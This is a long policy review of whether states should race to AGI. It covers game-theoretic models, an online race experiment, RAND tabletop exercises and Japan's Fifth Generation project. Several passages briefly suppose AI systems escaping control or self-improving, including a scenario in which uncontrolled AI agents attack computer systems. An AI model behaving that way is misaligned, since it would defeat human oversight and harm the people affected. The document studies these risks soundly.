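The earlier models suggest that a state should avoid becoming one more competitor. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds an exception. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and more firms mean more speed and a higher risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe would harm a firm that stayed out just as much, so it might as well try to win.

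A government project that put safety before speed could still offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more cautious, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. This works only if the competitors believe the project will stay careful, and the US-China commission's call for a race to AGI would have given them little reason to believe that.

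Whether rivals slow down is disputed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. If one company slows down a little, its rivals also slow down when the prize is large compared with what every surviving company keeps, and speed up when the prize is smaller. With the values Gan chose for three companies, the rivals don't react to a small slowdown and react only partly to a large one. A careful state laboratory might therefore lose the race without slowing its rivals much.

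In this model, a common limit on capability research reduces risk far more than having one fewer competitor. Three racing companies spend half their computing power on making AI more capable and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. With two companies the risk is 53%, and with four it is 81%. If the three had to follow the common limit that was best for them as a group, the risk would fall to 6%, and the most dangerous period of development would last 69 months instead of 18. The 75% figure comes from another group's scenario, so the comparisons matter more than the levels.

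Safety requirements alone achieve less because companies respond by speeding up. In Gan's model, when every company must raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, they all shift the rest to capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan expects the same weakness in the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. A government can set a speed limit without building AGI, but only for companies it can regulate.

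## Models of whether a government should accelerate

A government can slow its own AI companies but not a rival country's, so it has to choose between accelerating and holding back without knowing what the rival will do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models this choice as a game between two countries. The best choice in the game depends largely on how much a country would gain by reaching AGI first. Many arguments for and against a state AGI programme are also about the size of that gain.

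### RAND's two-country game

The two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and it gets a payoff of A. The other gets B, from using AGI once it spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than 50%. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or war between great powers.

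If the rival is cautious, a country expects 0.5A + 0.5B from also being cautious and (1 − x)A + xB − c from accelerating. Accelerating therefore changes its expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, which is its extra chance of being first, times the extra value of being first rather than second, minus the shared loss. If the rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does, so accelerating changes its expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B). This is always positive if being first is worth more than being second.

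A country should therefore always accelerate if its rival does. If the rival is cautious, the country should still accelerate when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate although both would prefer mutual caution. When (0.5 − x)(A − B) is less than c, the countries are in a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable.

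For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the temptation to accelerate is 0.2 × 60 = 12 before subtracting the shared cost. The table gives the expected payoffs for a shared cost below 12 and for one above it.

| Choices | c = 5 (prisoner's dilemma) | c = 20 (coordination game) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 77 for the faster country, 53 for the cautious one | 62 for the faster country, 38 for the cautious one |
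| Both accelerate | 65 each | 50 each |

At a cost of 5, each country can raise its payoff from 70 to 77 by accelerating alone, so both accelerate and end up with 65. At a cost of 20, accelerating alone lowers a country's payoff to 62, so neither gains by accelerating while the other holds back. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too, getting 50 instead of 38. In this model, fear of disaster makes restraint possible only if each side trusts the other to hold back.

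### How the aim changes the game

Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, with payoffs very different from those of current applications. This definition makes a large gap between A and B plausible. By contrast, a country that comes second in developing a scan reader can buy or copy the winner's. If being first is worth 12 and being second is worth 10, the temptation to accelerate is only 0.4, and any shared cost above that removes it. A very safe application might have a shared cost below 0.4, so both countries would accelerate, but this would do little harm.

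The payoffs are the ones governments expect, so announcing an AGI programme could change them before anyone builds anything. Suppose the shared cost is 8, and Chinese leaders think being first is worth 30 more than being second. The temptation is 6, so they are willing to hold back if the United States does. If they conclude from an American crash programme that the difference is 60, the temptation rises to 12 and they accelerate regardless of what the United States does.

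In RAND's model, both countries always agree on the payoffs, but real governments may not. One government is enough to start a race if it is convinced that it should accelerate whatever its rival does, because a sceptical rival that expects this should then accelerate too.

The gap between A and B could also be negative. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a country might do better by coming second, since it can learn from the first country's work. Neither country would then have a reason to hurry.

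### Repeated choices

Governments can revise their plans every year, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. In each round, either AGI arrives and the game ends, or it doesn't and both countries earn something from the AI they have so far. Speeding up would reduce a country's interim earnings but give it a better chance of being first. The country compares the lost earnings with the net gain, which is the value of that better chance minus the shared cost. It weights the loss by the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in that round and the net gain by the chance that it does. Mutual caution is stable if the weighted loss is larger.

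In the example with a cost of 5, the gain is 12 − 5 = 7. Caution has to earn only about 0.8 more per round than acceleration if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but 7 more if the chance is 50%. This is discouraging, because caution may earn less than acceleration before AGI arrives. Companies make money by selling each new model, and a country that slows them down gives up some of that money.

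Threatening to accelerate can help keep both countries cautious. Both might promise to stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both would accelerate for good. Suppose a country earns the same at either speed in the meantime, the cost is 5 and a cheater gets only one round's head start. The threat then works as long as AGI has less than about a 42% chance of arriving in a given round. If the chance is 10%, the threat works when the rival takes five rounds to notice the cheating, but not when it takes six. Secrecy therefore weakens the threat, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

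### Whether a worse disaster would stop a race

In RAND's game, both countries lose c even when the cautious one wins. This assumption fits dangers such as a war during the race, but it fits less well if the main danger is that the winning system escapes control, since a cautious winner might prevent that. In Armstrong and colleagues' model and in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, only the winner's safety counts.

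If the countries in the RAND example incurred c only when an accelerating country won, mutual caution would be stable when c was above about 17. Above 40, caution would be the better choice even against a rival that accelerated. In the original game, no value of c makes caution the better choice against such a rival.

The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* shows a similar pattern. Each country either pauses, which makes its system completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, and in a winner-takes-all race a safe loss is worth 0. For two evenly matched countries, when luck matters little, a mutual pause is stable under the paper's formulas once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, a country should pause even if its rival races.

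The outcome is worse when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both paused, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader should then pause, but the follower should race, which cuts the leader's chance of winning to 62%. Opponents of a pause fear this outcome. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

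The model probably overstates the benefits of caution, because in it a country that pauses can still win the race and then faces no risk. In reality, pausing wouldn't produce a superintelligence, and precautions might fail.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic about a race that has already started. Each country in Tan's model decides when to deploy AGI and expects its rival to deploy if it waits. A catastrophe would ruin both countries whichever one caused it, so its size cancels out when they compare deploying with waiting. In RAND's game, c also cancels out when the rival accelerates. Tan finds a "suicide region" in which countries deploy although they expect the result to be a net loss, and this region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

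The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if waiting a few more months would neither make the system safer nor persuade the rival to wait too. Tan also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing, which is the most disputed premise in the debate.

Tan suggests making developers liable for unsafe deployment or sharing the winner's prize. A court could impose liability on a company, but probably not on a superpower. Sharing the prize works well in RAND's example. If the winner gave 20 of its 100 to the loser, the temptation to accelerate would fall from 12 to 4, below the smaller of the two costs in the table. But the loser would have to trust a much more powerful country to keep its promise.

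### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. The case has four premises: developing AGI soon is feasible; whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage; a country's security depends on who gains that advantage; and a rival is racing or probably will. A government that accepts all four has good reason to think it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that in a race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

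Supporters also argue that acceleration could help with safety. Researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to align them, because results from weaker systems may not carry over. Advanced systems could also do some of the alignment research themselves. If so, slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it to work on safety at the most dangerous stage, while a country in a close race could not. Aligned AGI could also help cure diseases and make people richer, and acceleration would bring those benefits sooner.

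Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing isn't in any country's interest, even the likely winner's. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) make a related argument. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and argue that this is what makes racing to it so dangerous. A rival would have reason to attack the project, and losing control of the system would threaten the country that built it. Even a controlled system would give a few people decisive power over their fellow citizens. That could make a coup much easier, so an American programme meant to defend democracy could end up destroying it.

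Some of these critical papers share authors, so they are not fully independent of one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote the later paper with Rendall, and Dung co-wrote *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with six others.

### Whether AGI would be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's demanding definition of a decisive strategic advantage: enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination". Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence would provide this only if it brought a very sudden increase in military power, since rivals could match or obstruct a gradual one. It would also have to stop nuclear-armed rivals from credibly threatening to retaliate.

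Being first may not be enough for such a leap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29. The size of the lead therefore matters, and a large lead is hard to keep. Rivals can train their own models on a leading model's answers, or steal the model. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 in 2025, and only the top level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state.

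Military power also takes time to build. A country with excellent weapons designs still needs factories to make the weapons, and progress in robotics has been slower than progress in software.

The nuclear condition may be even harder to meet. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon gives reasons to think nuclear deterrence would survive. An attacker couldn't test a first strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or deliver bombs by other means. Fearon is more worried that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, a danger a state could still face after winning the race.

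Rapid self-improvement by AI systems could turn a small lead into a huge one. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it would also make people more likely to lose control of those systems, in which case no country would have the advantage. This makes pursuing a huge lead riskier but doesn't show that one is unattainable, so a government could accept their argument and still decide to take the risk.

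A decisive advantage therefore seems possible but far from certain. In RAND's terms, these doubts raise B and lower the expected value of A, which reduces the temptation to accelerate. Some temptation remains, because a large military or economic lead would be valuable even if it fell well short of world domination.

### Whether the rival will race anyway

Chinese plans contain little about reaching AGI first, but a rival that isn't racing now could start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this with small payoff tables, in which the numbers only rank each country's preferences. In the version that supporters of racing have in mind, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

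They then cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. They also cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, because of doubts about a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That is true only in the strict sense. With these numbers, racing is as good as restraint against a cautious rival and better against a racing one (1 instead of 0), so a government that was at all unsure of its rival would still race. The argument works only if something breaks the tie in favour of restraint, such as gains from cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think there are such gains, for instance from joint safety research and shared rules on testing. But the case against racing then depends on cooperation being available.

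Katzke and Futerman assume that mutual restraint is far better for both countries than racing. In their game, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as RAND's coordination game. The payoff of 10 reflects how dangerous they think superintelligence would be, so a government that doesn't share that fear won't accept it.

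They also give an example of how a government might race despite knowing the danger. American leaders think they have a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, so they see a 10% risk of disaster in building one. If they don't build it, they think there is a 20% chance that China will, which they would consider a disaster whether or not China could control it. They build it because 10% is the smaller risk.

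Changing either assumption about China can change this conclusion. If American restraint reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%, holding back would be safer. If China were sure to control its system, and Chinese dominance were only half as bad as losing control, racing and holding back would be equally bad. People who want to race tend to treat the risk from China as fixed, while their critics think it depends largely on what the United States does.

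Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think no real government is in that position, because its own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. This claim is plausible but hard to test.

### Whether speed costs safety

RAND's model assumes that accelerating creates a risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to expect one. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of ability before more powerful ones replace them, so less safety work gets done by the time dangerous systems arrive. This holds even if alignment research needs advanced models to study.

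The argument holds if everything else stays the same, but a state programme could change other things. If it doubled the speed of development and tripled the number of safety researchers, they would do one and a half times as much work at each level. Extra researchers can't speed up work on some problems, because an experiment may take months however many people work on it. A government that starts a programme to win is also unlikely to spend most of its new money on safety.

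Much safety research is useful only if somebody can stop when it reveals a danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that finding a model too dangerous to release achieves little if competition forces its release anyway. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Miles Brundage reports that companies once held some models back for many months, but by 2025 typically gave outside testers only days or weeks. He thinks the change is due partly to better safety procedures and partly to competition.

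Alignment alone also wouldn't remove most of the dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misuse, preventive war, a gradual transfer of power to machines and a series of shocks that together cause society to collapse. Solving these takes laws, diplomacy and public debate, which are hard to speed up. They accept that aligned AGI might help, but argue that a race would leave societies too little time to respond.

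Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead is the best answer to these concerns, because a country far ahead could slow down when it needed to. But it would have to be willing to give up part of its lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do so, since it has sought global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about aligning a superintelligence. A government that builds support for a programme by promising victory may also find it hard to explain a pause.

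Sarah Kreps offers a different argument for speed. Kreps thinks that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend, and that getting through it faster could reduce the risk that they go to war by mistake. Once built, AGI could help leaders predict how an adversary would react to a blockade or sanctions.

This argument supports openness at least as much as speed. Kreps assumes that governments can see roughly how their rivals are doing, from test results and computing power use, for example, but a race gives them reasons to hide this information. Kreps also expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. If some current systems already come close, much less of that uncertain period remains for a crash programme to shorten.

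### Preventive attack and deterrence

A state may attack a rival's project because it believes AGI will give a decisive advantage, even if that belief is false. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders think the technology can do. A government that announces it will win a decisive advantage therefore runs a risk of attack that a government developing medical software does not.

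Katzke and Futerman argue that an American superintelligence project would face a dilemma. If China could steal the results, the project wouldn't secure a lasting lead. If China couldn't steal them, it might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. They see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but something so large would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

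A fourth possibility is that China understands the threat but decides that attacking a nuclear-armed country would be worse. This is one reason Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive war would happen. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The dispute between the United States and China over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also lead to war.

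AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence without any attack on a data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how better intelligence analysis might reveal the positions of submarines and missile launchers. A state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might prepare to launch them on an ambiguous warning. Narrow military AI could create the same danger, so giving up on AGI would not be enough to avoid it.

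Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose preventing a race through "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which states threaten to disable any rival project that gets close to superintelligence. States would begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and use missiles only as a last resort. This needs much less trust than a treaty, and it could give researchers more time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves study but doubt that it would last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let states build powerful systems without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. Stronger computer security could leave missiles as the only credible threat. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was hiding a project there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

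Mueller describes three ways to make an attack less attractive: protect the facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival and reward it for restraint. The threat of retaliation is a weak deterrent to secret sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it. Reassurance would address the cause of the rival's fear, but it is hard to combine with a declared aim of dominating everyone else.

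It also depends on being able to check what the other side is doing, and experts disagree about whether that is possible. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, think military and civilian AI are so similar and so closely connected that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for instance by using distinct hardware.

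Katzke and Futerman's view applies better to a separate government laboratory than to companies that sell the same models to hospitals and armies. Two governments might therefore find it easier to verify a ban on dedicated state AGI projects than a limit on AGI itself, but such a ban would leave private companies free to keep building AGI.

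## Experiments and exercises with people in simulated races

Game theory shows what rational players would do in a race, but real people may miscalculate, copy each other or care about things the payoffs leave out. Two researchers have paid hundreds of people to play a simple race online, and others have asked officials and experts to act as governments and companies in an AI crisis.

### An online race for small prizes

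For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. 340 of them finished. Their average age was about 28, and 44% were South African. Each earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on the race.

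The experimenters paired each player with a stranger, and the two acted as rival companies racing for "technological supremacy". The instructions didn't mention AI. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also earned a player more points that round. If both were safe they earned 1 point each, and if both were unsafe they earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

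A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe half the time ran a 30% risk. The loser ran no such risk, and the winner's setback did not hurt the loser. This is an important difference from most models of an AGI race, in which a disaster harms everyone.

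From the second round on, players chose unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% versions, although the experimenters had predicted that they would do so less often in the 90% version. In the 10% version, which the experimenters added later, players chose unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation, and may not be due to the risk alone, because the experimenters ran the versions at different times and with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of players in the 10% version but 23% in the 60% version. Players' willingness to gamble, which the experimenters measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

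The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. The odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was much weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.057 for players who had just chosen safe themselves).

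The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about 26%, so a player with a 50% chance when level would have a 57% chance when one step behind. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. When players had chosen unsafe in the previous round, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. The experimenters looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed.

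Players fell behind by choosing safe more often than their rivals, not by random assignment, so they may have been different kinds of people from those who were ahead. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would be a better test. The experiment offers only slight support for the prediction, from Armstrong and colleagues' model, that weaker teams take more risks.

### What theory predicts for the same game

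The payoffs show how much the risk should have mattered. The table gives the points a player can expect over a race of average length, and the last column shows the choices players made.

| Maximum risk of setback | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a rival who is always safe | Actual unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
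| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

If players had to choose between always playing safe and always playing unsafe, unsafe would be the better choice at 10%, whatever the rival did. At 60% and 90%, the race would be a coordination game, like RAND's two-country game when the shared danger is large. Even then, a safe player facing an unsafe rival would expect only about 5 points and would do better by switching to unsafe play.

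Real players can respond to each other, so the experimenters added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Always choosing safe is then no longer stable, because a rival can choose unsafe once, copy safe moves from then on, and win by half a step at little risk. At 10% and 60%, the only equilibria have both players choosing unsafe in every round. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to start safe and copy each other, so neither ever chooses unsafe.

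Theory therefore predicts that players will switch from always being unsafe to always being safe between 60% and 90%, but their behaviour didn't change. At 90%, two players who were always unsafe could expect about 14p each, compared with £1.18 if they were always safe. The experimenters also built a model in which more profitable strategies spread through a population. It matches the averages best when profit has very little influence on which strategies spread, so the match is weak evidence about what players were thinking.

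If governments behaved like these players, making a race more dangerous wouldn't be enough to slow it down. But a minister who saw a 90% risk of catastrophe would presumably think harder than a player who might lose a few pounds.

### Officials and experts in role

Role-playing exercises have more realistic players and problems. In the game *Intelligence Rising*, players act for the United States, China and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version after 30 game events. The game's designers wanted to explore plausible futures and find gaps in research, but also to educate players and "promote shared visions for beneficial AI". Facilitators of 43 later games report that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Their account relies on their own experience, so it may give too much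 weight to the most memorable games.

RAND's exercises are shorter and more standardised. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions in which 10 to 16 players act as senior officials advising the US president, with a facilitator as national security adviser. The players discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and recommend a response. They then learn that the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and discuss it again. RAND analysts search notes of the discussion for disputed questions and for tools or plans that players wished they had.

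Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has since reported hundreds of simulations. RAND has also published separate accounts of several scenarios, including one on rival AGI programmes (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*) and one on a pandemic (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers sessions that RAND's European branch developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

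| Scenario | Runs | Players | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Usual format is 10 to 16 per run | China pursues AGI, and a US company claims to have it |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in total | Uncontrolled AI agents attack computer systems and machines |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in total | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic |
| European exercises | 3 | 15 to 20 senior officials per session | Criminals exploit a government-backed AI model |

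Two Moonshots comes closest to testing how a rival reacts to a state's AGI aim. Players first read intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They often proposed more investment in American AI and looser energy regulations, and some proposals included giving companies access to classified data. How far they were willing to go depended on how large and lasting they thought a first-mover advantage would be. Players who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

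The value of being first and the size of the shared danger also determine the outcome of RAND's two-country game. This suggests that people with policy experience find those questions natural to ask, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the same organisation produced both.

The players' reactions don't show how much the AGI aim contributed. A $200 billion programme with a one-year deadline might have alarmed them even if China had wanted only better factory robots. China's actual Five-Year Plan sets no budget or deadline for AGI. It also isn't clear whether the fictional China declared its aim openly. Girven writes that China "announces" the programme, while Predd and colleagues describe American intelligence reporting a decision. A secret that spies uncover may seem more sincere and threatening than a public announcement, which might be a bluff or an attempt to attract investors.

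In Robot Insurgency, players had to respond to a deadly cyberattack before they knew who was behind it. They wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan if it was China, and to get China's help shutting down networks if it was an AI system that had escaped control. They thought doing both would be very hard. A race to AGI could make this dilemma worse, because governments that already expect an attack from each other may be quicker to blame a rival for an accident.

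The European exercises show a possible limit of state control. In the first half, officials had some leverage over FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safety constraints and that anyone could download, and officials lost that leverage. A government that builds a careful AGI may face the same problem if others can soon copy it without the precautions.

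These exercises are useful for finding out what officials would want to know and which plans they lack. They are poor evidence of how often a real government would accelerate, because they have no control group and the published findings mostly describe what "participants" thought without counting how many held each view. Their realism also varies. In Robot Insurgency, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. RAND invited people partly because they had shown an interest in AI, so the participants may take AGI more seriously than the average minister.

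The scenario writers also decide much of what happens. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised loss of control because its potential harm is so large. That is a reasonable way to prepare for a crisis, but rogue AI appearing in the exercise is not evidence that it is likely. Both kinds of study also have funders who worry about advanced AI. Han received money from the Future of Life Institute. RAND's donors for this work include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of that institute, though RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

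### A direct test of the aim

None of these studies varied the goal. All the paid players sought "technological supremacy", and everyone in Two Moonshots faced a Chinese AGI programme. The nearest precedent is *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 study in which GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, tested messages about an AI arms race on members of the American public. In August 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) called for an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Its designers could learn much more if some groups faced a Chinese programme with a different aim.

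Researchers could test whether an openly stated AGI goal changes how rivals respond by briefing groups of officials and experts on a rival's $200 billion programme. Every briefing would describe the same deadline, staff and computing power, but a random half of the groups would read that the goal was AGI, and the rest that it was AI for medicine and industry. Each group would divide a fixed budget between speed and safety, then decide whether to offer talks or attempt sabotage. Scorers who didn't know which briefing a group had read would rate its decisions on a scale chosen in advance. Another version could describe the goal as "general AI", to test whether the ambiguity of the Chinese term matters.

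The briefing should also vary whether a government or a company runs the programme, since private companies already pursue AGI. Suppose 60% of groups accelerated in response to a government AGI programme and 40% in response to a government programme for applications, while the figures for a company were 50% and 40%. Naming AGI as the goal would then raise the share of groups that accelerated by 20 percentage points for a government but only 10 for a company.

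Such a test would need many groups, because a group that decides together gives only one result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60%, researchers would need about 97 groups for each version, or more than 2,300 people in groups of 12. Comparing governments with companies would take several times as many groups. Asking people to decide alone would be much cheaper, with about 200 people needed for the basic comparison, but it would leave out the arguments between colleagues that shape real decisions.

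The online race could test whether the word "AGI" alone affects how people play. All pairs would play as governments with identical payoffs, but half would read that they were building AGI and half that they were building a medical scan reader. Other pairs could play for a larger winner's prize, to separate the effect of the label from the effect of higher stakes. A setback should also make both players lose their earnings, because a real catastrophe would harm both sides.

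Neither test would show whether aiming at AGI changes how carefully developers work. To find out, researchers could give teams of programmers the same general-purpose model, budget and deadline, and ask them all to build the same medical tool. They would tell half the teams that the tool was a step towards AGI, and the other half that it was only for hospitals. They would then count the safety tests each team ran and how often it delayed a release because of a problem. Teams that thought they were working towards AGI might test more because the consequences seemed larger, or less because they wanted to reach it first.

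## Earlier state programmes with an openly ambitious goal

Governments have announced very ambitious goals before, and historians know how their rivals responded. The closest case to an AGI programme is Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which publicly aimed at intelligent machines. The wartime Manhattan Project shows what happened to a crash programme after the fear behind it proved unfounded, but it can't show the effects of announcing a goal because it was secret.

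### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year plan to build a "fifth generation" of computers. Earlier generations had differed mainly in their hardware, which went from vacuum tubes to transistors to denser and denser chips, but the fifth was meant to reason. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the American response, describes the goal as machines capable of human intelligence, which is close to what people now call AGI.

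The Fifth Generation planners chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They also wanted many processors to work on a problem at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, between 1982 and 1992. The project employed around 100 young engineers.

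The project was about prestige as well as computing. Foreigners often accused Japan of living off other countries' science, and the organisers hoped to answer them with original research to be shared internationally. In a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), the American AI pioneer John McCarthy interpreted the project as an attempt to break the habit of copying. Others saw it as a plan to dominate the next great industry. The American magazine Creative Computing (1984) said that Japan would package and sell knowledge as other nations sold energy or food.

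The project didn't produce a machine with human intelligence, or any important commercial product. A June 1992 *New York Times* article, quoted by Watkins, an economist at San José State University, called it Japan's "Lost Generation" but credited it with training hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. That number presumably includes many outside the central team.

Specialists judged the project more favourably. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could guide the design of both hardware and software, and for large gains from parallel processing. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argued that critics had used the wrong standard, because the project's purpose was basic research and not commercial success. That is a fair defence against the complaint about products, but the project still fell far short of the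 goal that had alarmed other countries.

### How far the American programme was a reaction

In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the US military, began the Strategic Computing programme. By 1993 the programme had spent just over $1 billion, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project. Its public plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised a broad range of "machine intelligence technology" and three military uses: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help commanders manage a naval battle.

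Part of the motive predated the Japanese announcement. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had wanted more money for research since 1979. He thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were ready for major advances. But in his first proposal for the programme, in September 1982, he justified its cost by saying that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology.

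DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, didn't think Japan was a serious threat. He and Kahn went to see the Japanese work and concluded it was far behind American research and on the wrong technical path. Cooper still cited the threat in private talks with members of Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, and he said he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for this argument.

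Congress was easy to persuade because Japanese companies had already taken much of the American market for cars and memory chips. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who had co-written an alarming book about Japan's Fifth Generation project, told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable and recommended DARPA, which had long funded his research, as part of the answer. A senior congressional aide complained that the agency seemed indifferent to Japan and urged it to spend well over the $50 million it had requested for the first year.

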